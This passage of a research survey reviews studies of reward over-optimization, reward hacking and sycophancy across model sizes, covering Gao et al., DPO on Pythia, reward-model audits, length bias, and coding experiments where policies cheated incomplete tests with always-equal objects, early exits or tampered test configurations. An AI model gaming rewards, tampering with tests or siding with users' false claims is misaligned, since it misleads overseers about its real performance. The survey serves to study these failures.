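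The experiment probably contains no adversarial Goodhart, because its policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The paper warns that its laws may not hold for policies that can.

### Varying one quantity at a time

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model while fixing the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons. With larger reward models, the true reward peaked higher, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α was almost the same at every size, and the improvement came entirely from a lower β. In this experiment, larger reward models made over-optimization milder and later.

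The experiments that varied the amount of data mostly used a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters. More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below it, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. A coin flip has a loss of 0.693 on this task. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above the threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster with more data. They did not cross the threshold with noticeably fewer comparisons, though the paper mentions that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

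To test the effect of policy size, the researchers compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, so the larger one did not exploit the proxy noticeably sooner. The gap between proxy score and gold score, which shows how much of the apparent gain is false, was also almost the same. The results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

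This last finding bears most directly on whether more capable policies hack their rewards more, but it rests on two policy sizes, only a factor of five apart. Gao and colleagues call their look at policy size brief and say that a closer study might find trends they missed. Both policies are also far less capable than current models. The result is evidence against a strong effect of policy size in that range, but it provides little evidence about larger policies.

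The method also cannot reproduce the over-optimization that comes from training on labelers' mistakes. A real labeler may choose an answer that only looks right, whereas the gold model's choices are right by definition. The proxies also share the gold model's GPT-3 architecture, so they may share some of its flaws, which would be treated as good judgment in the experiment.

### Four policy sizes instead of two

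In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) extended the comparison to Qwen3 policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The task was to write short stories. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The gold model agreed with the votes on 79% of the pairs it had not seen.

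The proxies in this study are generative reward models, or judges, which read two stories and write down which is better instead of scoring each one. Some judges answered immediately and others reasoned first. During training, the policies kept writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare and learned from its choices through online DPO.

Under the judges that answered immediately, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. Under a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering, the largest policy reached the highest peak but began to decline first. The gold ratings of the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, at around 460 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130.

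The early decline resembles the effect that Gao and colleagues expected and did not find, but they compared peaks by KL divergence, while Raychev and colleagues compared them by training step. A policy that moves further with each step would peak at an earlier step even if over-optimization began at the same KL divergence. The surviving KL records from the newer study are too smoothed and incomplete to show whether this happened. Raychev and colleagues also ran each combination of policy and judge only once. Their result is a reason to doubt that policy size is harmless, but not yet good evidence that larger policies exploit their reward models more.

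The evidence for larger reward models is more consistent. Raychev and colleagues kept the policy at 4 billion parameters and gave Elo ratings to the five best snapshots of each run. When the reward model was a judge that answered immediately, sizes of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to average ratings of 1467, 1513 and 1630. The 163-point gap means that policies trained with the largest judge would be expected to win about 72% of comparisons against those trained with the smallest. Ratings kept improving even after the judge had become much larger than the policy. Larger reasoning judges also tended to do better, but the one with 8 billion parameters slightly outperformed the one with 14 billion.

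### How much more preference data is worth

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how their coefficients depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived one and tested it in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, two things limit how far training can raise average quality.

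A policy whose KL divergence from its starting point is at most K nats can raise the average true reward by at most σ√(2K), however good its reward model is. This explains why the gain at first grows in proportion to d.

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt, the data say something about roughly 2pM candidates for that prompt. A policy that knew the exact quality of each could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies, on average, no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Combining the limits gives

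gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons gets within a constant factor of this ceiling. The same bound holds if labelers make random mistakes of the kind the Bradley-Terry model describes.

If p is 1% and there are 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6, so moving the policy further than 7.6 nats does not raise the ceiling on the gain any more. With a million comparisons, this limit is 9.9 nats. Ten times as much data therefore raises the limit by about 2.3 nats and the ceiling by only 14%. If the developer keeps the policy within 5 nats in both cases, the extra data does not raise the ceiling at all.

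The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers collected 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from real users and paired the answers to each prompt, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 comparisons up to the full set, adding prompts to increase the amount of data. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

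A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks for the smallest proxy, 98.9% for the middle one and 97.2% for the largest. A straight line in M explained only 57% for the smallest proxy. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because a curve in plain log M did almost as well throughout, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the researchers randomly flipped a third of the labels. Over the range tested, the two curves have nearly the same shape, and both show sharply diminishing returns.

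In the fitted curve, half of the improvement in the peak between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is reached by about 10,000 comparisons, or 3% of the data. Going from 300,000 to 3 million would add only 30% as much as going from 600 to 300,000 did.

More data reduces over-optimization, but a large reduction would take far more labels than a developer could afford. The bound does not include the size of the policy or the reward model. A larger reward model might still help by generalizing better from one prompt to another, which would mean a higher p, but p is also inside the logarithm. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and trained no policies. Their result covers only random errors, not biases that most labelers share.

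### Audits of real reward models

Developers train real reward models on judgments from people or other models, and have no gold model to check them against. An auditor can instead write pairs of answers in which one is clearly better and see which gets the higher score. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) did this for eight public reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters.

Their test contains 967 pairs, just over half of them about law, policy and compliance. For those, two attorneys wrote or revised good answers with the help of language models. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to add one specific flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The remaining pairs came from an existing benchmark of general instructions. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the good answer, where guessing would give 50%. The flawed answer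 relies on invented or unsupported sources in "false authority" pairs, agrees too readily with the user or leaves out needed caveats in "sycophancy" pairs, and answers a different question in "off-topic" pairs.

| Reward model | Parameters | All pairs | False authority | Sycophancy | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6B | 67.5% | 56.6% | 82.9% | 52.2% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 70.0% | 89.9% | 63.3% | 52.2% |
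| GRM (Llama 3.2) | 3B | 74.2% | 55.1% | 64.8% | 88.9% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3B | 82.8% | 78.3% | 81.9% | 81.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% | 83.8% | 78.6% | 47.4% |
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 8B | 71.8% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 53.5% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8B | 84.1% | 72.2% | 85.7% | 92.0% |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 79.9% | 83.8% | 82.9% | 66.8% |

The largest model does worse overall than a 3-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model from another developer. Liu and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not solve the problem, and their figures support this. They also write that the 20-billion-parameter model trails these two on most types of flaw, but in their figures it loses to each of them on only five of the 13 types, beats each on six and ties on two. Its lower average comes largely from the off-topic pairs, which make up almost a quarter of the test.

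The two InternLM2 models allow a cleaner comparison of sizes because they come from the same developer. The larger one, which is eleven times the size of the smaller, scored 10 points higher overall and 83% on sycophancy, up from 63%. But it was worse at spotting false authority, where the score fell from 90% to 84%. The larger model still scored lower than a 3-billion-parameter model from a different developer.

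### Length bias and other biases at two sizes

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Two of them provide another size comparison, because they have 0.6 and 8 billion parameters but share the Skywork training pipeline and the Qwen3 family of base models.

To test for length bias, the researchers used school math problems, where an answer can grow longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, they had a model write a correct solution and an incorrect one, then expand the correct one to about 477 words. The original correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. A reward model without length bias should prefer the short and long correct solutions to the incorrect one equally often.

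An older reward model, built on the small language model DeBERTa, had the familiar bias toward long answers. It chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was long, but only 49.5% of the time when it was short, which is no better than guessing. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers had curated their data to remove the preference for long answers.

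The table compares the two Skywork models. The sycophancy row shows how often each reward model preferred an answer that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, counting only questions the model got right when the user offered no opinion. The last row shows accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models.

| Test | 0.6B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the correct solution when it is short | 79.3% | 84.9% |
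| Picks the correct solution when it is long | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Loss of accuracy from length | 11.8 points | 13.9 points |
| Sides with a user's wrong answer | 43.1% | 23.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 69.8% | 85.4% |

The larger model is more accurate with both short and long solutions, but its accuracy drops slightly more when solutions are long. If rewriting introduced mistakes into the long versions, some of this drop is justified. Sycophancy, by contrast, fell by almost half, and the penalty for answers that express uncertainty shrank from 31 to 23 points.

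Differences between models of the same size were larger than this difference between sizes. Among the three reward models with 8 billion parameters, the loss due to length was 7.5, 13.9 and 25 points, and the models sided with a user's wrong answer between 24% and 58% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI was more sycophantic than the Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters.

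The measured effect of model size on length bias also depends on the test. On RewardBench 2, the smaller Skywork model's scores correlated with answer length at 0.47, compared with 0.30 for the larger model, which suggests that the bias shrinks with size. But those figures pool answers to different prompts, some of which call for longer answers than others. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.07. Comparisons within a prompt matter more for training, because the policy learns which of several answers to one prompt scores best.

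Developers can often reduce length bias without a larger model. Fein and colleagues calculated the average difference between a reward model's internal activations on long and short correct solutions, then removed that component before the model computed its score. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, this raised accuracy on long solutions from 71.0% to 81.4% and left accuracy on short ones almost unchanged. The same method failed on sycophancy because it also removed the model's tendency to agree with users who were right.

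Reward models rely on several features that each correlate with quality and with one another. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting for only one of them can shift optimization toward the others. The paper cites two earlier methods for removing length bias. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

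### Accuracy in an audit and results in training

An audit tests a reward model on a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones. Raychev and colleagues tested judges in both settings. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model on existing stories more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the immediate judges got higher ratings from the gold model than policies trained with the reasoning judges.

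Further training could also make a judge more accurate but worse for training a policy. One 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of pairs after 250 steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. In another run, between steps 320 and 460, a policy's rating from the judge it was trained against rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings are on separate scales, so only the directions of change can be compared.

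The gold model in this study also answers immediately and comes from the same Qwen3 family as the judges, so it may favor policies trained by judges that resemble it. When the researchers had a different and much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the policies trained with the immediate judges in 42, close to an even split, so it remains uncertain which kind of judge is better for training. Whichever is better, proxy ratings rose while gold ratings fell within a single run, and this happened in training with a judge that had done well on existing stories.

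## The same recipe at several model sizes: reward hacking, length and lost skills

Researchers isolate the effect of a policy's size by training small and large versions of a model with the same recipe and comparing them. Two early results seem to conflict. In one, small language models lost some of their general skills in preference training, but large ones did not. In the other, more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more than less capable agents did.

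### Skills lost in training

Preference training can weaken abilities it was not meant to change, such as answering trivia questions. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an alignment tax and warn that developers might not adopt a technique that causes large losses.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared the average accuracy of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on seven standard tests before and after preference training. When the prompt contained no worked examples, training lowered the average score of small models but raised that of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. When the prompt contained examples, the two large models scored about the same before and after training.

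Worked examples show a base model what kind of answer a test requires. The large models improved only when they were given no examples, so they had probably become better at working out what kind of answer was required, rather than gaining knowledge. To explain why large models kept their skills, Bai and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models were much less prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training.

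The loss of skills also depends on the training recipe. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage to prevent this. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy that initially scored 71.4% on the MMLU exam. Its score fell to 69.4% after training with the PPO algorithm, a 32-billion-parameter reward model and 16 sampled answers per prompt. With GRPO instead of PPO and the same reward model, it stayed at 71.4%.

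### Capable agents and flawed rewards

Early experiments on reinforcement learning agents that were not language models showed the opposite trend. The experimenters made agents more capable by using larger models, giving them finer control over their actions, reducing the noise in their observations, and training them longer. More capable agents often earned a higher measured reward but a lower true reward. In some cases, their behavior changed abruptly once capability passed a threshold, and the true reward fell sharply. Tests on agents just below such a threshold would have given little warning of the drop.

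These two results are compatible. The seven tests covered skills that the reward did not measure, and a large model can keep those skills while still exploiting flaws in the reward.

Bai and colleagues also looked for such exploitation by splitting their preference data in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The two scores were similar until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that reward model. Policies of various sizes showed a similar pattern against 52-billion-parameter reward models. This method can't detect a bias that both halves of the data share.

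### DPO at three sizes

Rafailov and colleagues designed their 2024 experiments on DPO to study over-optimization. They trained models from the open Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. The three model sizes, seven values of λ and three training objectives gave 63 combinations. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset, at four points during one pass through the preference data and again at the end.

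All three objectives depend on the margin m from the DPO loss. Training changes the log-probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer, and m is the preferred answer's change minus the rejected answer's change, multiplied by λ.

| Objective | Loss | Loss at m = 1 | Loss at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | 0 | 4 |

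DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, SLiC's stops falling once the margin reaches 1, and IPO's rises again if the margin goes above 1. As this would suggest, IPO kept the policy closest to its starting point.

Under every objective, loosening the KL penalty first raised the win rate and then lowered it. At the same λ, the smallest model moved much further from its starting point than the larger models, and it began to over-optimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimization, and with IPO it showed little or none.

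Some of this difference may come from stronger optimization of the smallest model rather than from its size. Under DPO the policy is also the reward model, so the two grow together. Gao and colleagues varied their sizes separately and found that a larger reward model reduced over-optimization, while policy size made little difference. The larger Pythia models may therefore have done better because they learned the preferences more accurately, not because larger policies exploit errors less.

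Even for the largest model, most runs with a weak KL penalty reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the data and then got worse. Repeated training on the same examples can't explain the decline, because it began before the model had seen the whole dataset once.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the DPO loss not controlling how much probability a policy gives to answers outside the preference data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and two labelers compared the first two and disagreed about which was better. The DPO loss is lowest when training favors neither of those two over the other. A policy that gives each of them half of the probability achieves this, but so does one that gives nearly all of its probability to the third answer, which no labeler has seen. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so a policy can achieve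 a low loss in many ways while drifting toward text that nobody has judged.

### Why small models lean on length

The same experiments tested whether model size affects verbosity. An earlier paper, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, had shown that DPO can strongly amplify a small bias in the data. In its two datasets, the preferred answers were on average only 5% and 8% longer than the rejected ones, but a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with ordinary DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. The answers also grew longer as λ fell.

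To compare sizes, Rafailov and colleagues sampled answers to new prompts from each trained model and fitted a straight line:

log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = γ · length(y) + error.

The left side shows how much more likely training has made the answer y, and λ times that is DPO's implicit reward. R² is the share of the variation in this quantity that length explains. An R² of 0.8 would mean that training changed answers' likelihood mainly according to their length, while 0.1 would mean that other qualities mattered far more.

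Length explained much more of the variation in the smallest model than in the two larger ones. It also explained more at every size when a strong KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that both effects arise because a model with limited capacity, or one held close to its starting point, learns the simplest feature that helps separate preferred answers from rejected ones. A small model can easily learn that longer summaries tend to be preferred, but it must understand a post to judge whether a summary captures the point.

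R² measures length's share of the policy's change, however large that change is. This share is higher under a stronger penalty, even though answers grow longer under a weaker one. A strong penalty allows little change, and much of it is in length. A weak penalty allows more change in every respect, so answers can grow longer even as length's share falls.

For the same reason, a lower R² in the larger models doesn't show that they write shorter answers. Some correlation with length is also built into the measure. The log-ratio for an answer is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens, which are positive on average for answers sampled from the trained policy. Longer answers would tend to get higher values even if training had taught the model nothing about length. This alone could not produce a difference between sizes, but it makes R² hard to treat as a pure measure of length bias. The experiment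 is good evidence that the smallest model relied more on length, but weaker evidence that verbosity shrinks with scale, and it covers only three sizes from one model family.

The policies also exploited features other than length. The length paper had proposed subtracting a penalty proportional to length from the reward. When Rafailov and colleagues applied this penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model, its length-corrected win rate rose, but the model still over-optimized, perhaps even more than before.

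### Hacking that falls with size

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text. Given an image and a question, the model had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The rewards came from automatic rules instead of preferences, so this experiment bears on preference training only by analogy.

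The simplest reward, called "outcome-only", scored the form of the response and strongly favored refusals. A second reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added a check for keywords showing that the response mentioned what was in the image. A much larger model from the same Qwen3-VL family judged how many responses showed reward hacking, such as refusing a harmless request or inventing visual details. The table gives the results for images and questions with a clear correct decision.

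| Policy size | Outcome-only | With answer keywords | With answer and image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, though under the outcome-only reward almost all of the improvement came before 8 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter policy with answer keywords hacked less than the 32-billion-parameter policy with the outcome-only reward, so a better reward could reduce hacking as much as a larger model. The image check backfired at every size, because a model could satisfy it by naming objects without understanding the picture. In a separate chart-reading task, an image check done by a capable model instead of a keyword list lowered hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%.

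These percentages describe the level of hacking in the finished models. To measure the effect of training, Yao and colleagues had the judge compare each response with one from the same model before reinforcement learning. Under the outcome-only reward, the average change on a ten-point scale was −0.98 points at 2 billion parameters and −0.64 at 32 billion. The average damage from training therefore fell by only about a third between those sizes, while the level of hacking fell by more than half. At the largest size, training still made 54.9% of responses worse. With answer keywords, the average change was positive at every size, yet training made 40.0% of responses worse at 2 billion parameters, 41.7% at 8 billion and 26.4% at 32 billion.

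Whether hacking fell with model size also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, one exact refusal phrase earned 5 points and every other response lost 1 point. From 2 to 8 billion parameters, hacking stayed between 48% and 53% with GRPO and at 67 to 68% with RLOO, but fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with DAPO.

### Hacking that appears only in larger models

Coding experiments with flawed tests showed the reverse. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models with GRPO to solve programming problems. The reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete set, and a complete set measured true success. Programs could cheat the incomplete tests by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, exiting before the tests could fail, or tampering with the test configuration. The models received only the problem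 statement and had to discover these tricks themselves. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

The researchers also measured how well each model understood the flaw. They showed the model programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones. For each program, they asked whether it was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass while failing the task. The second column of the table gives the share of programs for which two AI judges rated the model's answers highly on all three questions.

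| Model size | Understands the flaw | Hack rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 7B | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 14B | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Beigi and colleagues describe this pattern as a threshold. The clear jump is between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The further rise at 14 billion may have little to do with size, because the 7-billion figures appear to come from a base model and the 14-billion figures from an instruction-tuned one. The instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.74 on understanding, close to the larger model's 0.78. Three sizes are also too few to distinguish a sudden threshold from a steep but smooth rise.

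The smallest model might have started hacking with more training. Even the 14-billion-parameter model began to hack regularly only after about 164 steps, and all sizes had the same training budget. Rare behaviors become common slowly under GRPO, and a small model may almost never try these hacks.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, understanding came before hacking. The model could judge whether a program was correct from around step 27, predict what the tests would accept from step 47, and explain how to exploit the difference from step 103. When the researchers switched to the accurate reward at about step 180, the hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the measure of understanding barely changed. After they restored the flawed reward, regular hacking returned within 22 steps. A low hack rate in a large model may therefore mean only that hacking doesn't earn more under its current reward.

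Instruction tuning, which often includes preference training, seems to strengthen this understanding. In all three model families tested at 7 to 8 billion parameters, the tuned version scored higher than the base version. The tuned Llama 3 model had the highest score in this comparison, 0.82, but hacked less than the other two tuned models, so a model that is better at recognizing exploits does not necessarily use them more.

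### Gains from larger policies and more prompts

Whether side effects matter more or less at scale also depends on how much preference training improves the model. Ouyang and colleagues found that preference training improved helpfulness more than making a model 100 times larger did. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports that the benefits of modest alignment interventions grow with model size. Bai and colleagues found that preference training improved large models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and that the improvement grew with size.

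Hou and colleagues found the opposite on reasoning tasks. They trained policies with 9 to 200 billion parameters against the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, which had learned from human preferences and labels for correct answers. The average gain on mathematics, coding and science tests fell from 4.4 points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest.

A larger model has fewer mistakes left to correct, so we should expect its gain to be somewhat smaller. The 9-billion-parameter policy started at an average of 32.3% on these tests, and its gain of 4.4 points corrected about 6.5% of its errors. The largest policy gained 1.9 points, which would be the same share of its errors if it started at about 71%. If it started at 50%, training corrected only 3.8% of its errors, so the benefit shrank by this measure too. The reward model may also have been too weak for the largest policy, which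 was about six times the reward model's size. But Hou and colleagues also saw the gain shrink with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so the size mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

Larger reward models helped mainly on reasoning. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the 9-billion-parameter policy did better with a 9-billion-parameter reward model than with a 32-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues suspect the larger reward model fitted noise in the human preferences.

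Training on more prompts produced diminishing returns. With more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising throughout training, but scores on most reasoning tests rose quickly and then leveled off. At ByteDance, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added 5 million new prompts to an original set of 1 million in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their smaller model, with about 25 billion parameters, had an overall test score of 37.7 with either set. Test scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined. The new prompts gave the policy more to answer but added no preference comparisons to the reward model's training data.

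Reward hacking may explain why the extra prompts did not help. A score above 0.5 meant that the reward model rated an answer above a reference answer, which was either a known solution or the best of several earlier attempts. About 90% of the new prompts got scores above 0.5, both with the smaller policy and with one of about 150 billion parameters. The researchers read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that merely raised the score. Hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores. Making the policy six times larger did not make these inflated scores less common.

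Shen and colleagues then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, on which the policy had not yet found an easy way to get a high score from the reward model. Combined with training on coding and mathematics first, this raised the overall score by 1.1 points at both sizes. Keeping 20% or 50% made the smaller model worse, because the extra prompts gave the policy more opportunities to exploit the reward model.

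### Easy and hard exploits

The trends may conflict because some exploits require little ability and others require a lot. Training favors whatever earns the most reward, so a model's behavior depends on how well it can do the task honestly compared with how well it can cheat. The table shows made-up average rewards for two models.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.3 | 0.7 |
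| Easy exploit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hard exploit | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the reward has only the easy flaw, training pushes the small model toward cheating and the large model toward honest work. If it has only the hard flaw, only the large model cheats. If it has both, both models cheat but in different ways, and a test for only one kind of cheating will show a misleading trend.

Writing longer responses is an easy exploit, and the smallest Pythia model relied on it most. Creating an object that compares as equal to anything requires knowing both the programming language and the test software, and the 1.5-billion-parameter coding model rarely managed this or the other two tricks. Rafailov and colleagues' hypothesis about limited capacity supports the first half of the explanation. But none of these experiments varied an exploit's difficulty while holding everything else constant, so the explanation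 as a whole is untested.

The multimodal results only partly fit this explanation. In the stress test, the fixed refusal phrase was easy to produce and received a higher reward than any honest answer, so models of every size should have adopted it. Hacking rates were indeed flat across sizes under GRPO and RLOO, but they fell with size under DAPO. The outcome-only reward also favored refusals at every size, yet the larger models hacked less. They may have started with fewer unnecessary refusals, so training had fewer to amplify.

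If the explanation is right, experiments on small models can overstate how serious length bias will be in a large model and miss exploits that only a large model can find. Bai and colleagues gave a similar warning about lost skills. Testing only their small models would have led a team to conclude that preference training makes language models less capable.

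## Sycophancy across model sizes and training stages

Sycophancy is the standard example of inverse scaling, in which a behavior gets worse as models get larger. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) first reported that Anthropic's models agreed with users' stated views more often as they grew, up to 52 billion parameters. In the same experiment, the amount of preference training made little difference. This result is therefore weak evidence that preference training causes sycophancy, and later studies have tried to find out which stage of training is responsible.

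### Agreement with the user's opinion

In each question of this test, a user gives a short biography, states an opinion and asks the model to pick one of two answers. For example, Alice is a researcher who thinks recent work on text generation has made remarkable progress, and she asks whether most of that work is on the wrong track. Other questions concern philosophy and politics. People disagree about the answers, so a model that ignored users' opinions should match them about half the time.

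Perez and colleagues tested models after different numbers of reinforcement learning steps. Larger models agreed more even at zero steps, when they had only been pretrained. The researchers suggested that models learn this from internet text, where people often talk to others who share their views. Later papers describe the result inconsistently. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) write in one passage that preference training increased sycophancy in Anthropic's models, and in another that it did not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it.

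Wei and colleagues put the same kinds of question to Google's PaLM models. Agreement rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. These were base models, so preference training had no part in the increase. Instruction tuning raised agreement at every size, by an average of 26.0% at 8 billion parameters. This tuning was supervised fine-tuning on example answers, not preference training. Wei and colleagues suspect that the examples did not teach the models to tell a user's opinions from their instructions. In preliminary tests, the researchers saw no significant sycophancy in ChatGPT or Google's Bard.

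They found no obvious reason why larger models should agree more, but mentioned that larger models may be better at working out which answer matches the user's opinion. This could make agreement rise with size even if models of every size were equally inclined to agree. Suppose every model picks the matching answer 80% of the time when it recognizes it, and guesses between two answers when it doesn't. A small model that recognizes the matching answer in 20% of questions would agree with the user 56% of the time, and a large model that recognizes it in 90% would agree 77% of the time.

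A second experiment used plainly false statements, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt included no user opinion, every instruction-tuned PaLM model except the smallest rejected nearly all of them. When the user, introduced as a professor of mathematics, agreed with the false statement, all the models tended to agree too. Even the largest model gave up correct answers, although theory suggests that larger models' greater knowledge should protect them from sycophancy on questions of fact.

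Wei and colleagues also trained the models briefly on generated examples in which a claim's truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion, leaving out claims that the model could not judge without help. After 1,000 training steps, agreement on the opinion questions fell by 4.7% to 10.0%, depending on the model. On the addition test, the larger models became almost perfectly accurate whatever the user believed. The 8-billion-parameter model instead began to agree with every false statement, perhaps because it had never been able to distinguish true claims from false ones. The method therefore corrected the larger models more reliably, although they had started out more sycophantic.

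### Trends that reverse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse. The contest drew 99 entries, and 11 won third prizes. The judges awarded no first or second prize, partly because few entries showed that the failure would matter in practice. None of the winning tasks tests sycophancy, so the contest neither confirms nor contradicts the result from Anthropic's models.

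Two of the causes that McKenzie and colleagues propose could apply to sycophancy. One is imitation of unwanted patterns in the training text, which is close to the explanation Perez and colleagues gave. The other is a distractor, an easier task that resembles the real one. In one winning entry, models had to round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits. Small models guessed, while many larger ones did the distractor task instead, rounding to two decimal places and choosing 93786.33.

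The distractor may stop misleading models as they grow larger still. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran all 11 tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters, the largest of which used about five times the training compute of the largest model in the contest. Performance kept falling on only four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and improved throughout on one. On several of the six, however, the largest model still did no better than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues also found the opposite pattern on one task, where performance improved at first and then got worse.

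If repeating the user's opinion distracts a model from judging the question, a large enough model might learn to ignore that distraction on questions of fact. There is less reason to expect this on opinion questions, which have no correct answer. The PaLM results fit this explanation. By 540 billion parameters, performance on six of the contest's tasks had started to improve again, while agreement with users' opinions was still rising. But the results stop at that size, and today's leading models are far more capable than PaLM, so neither pattern is a good guide to them.

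### Base models that hardly agreed

In 2023 a blogger asked OpenAI's models the questions about language research and got a different result. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* recounts that the blogger found little or no sycophancy in the base models, and clear agreement with the user only in some later, fine-tuned models. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, barely above chance, and agreement did not rise with size. Two fine-tuned models of the same size, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, differed greatly in sycophancy, which suggests that the difference came from training data rather than size.

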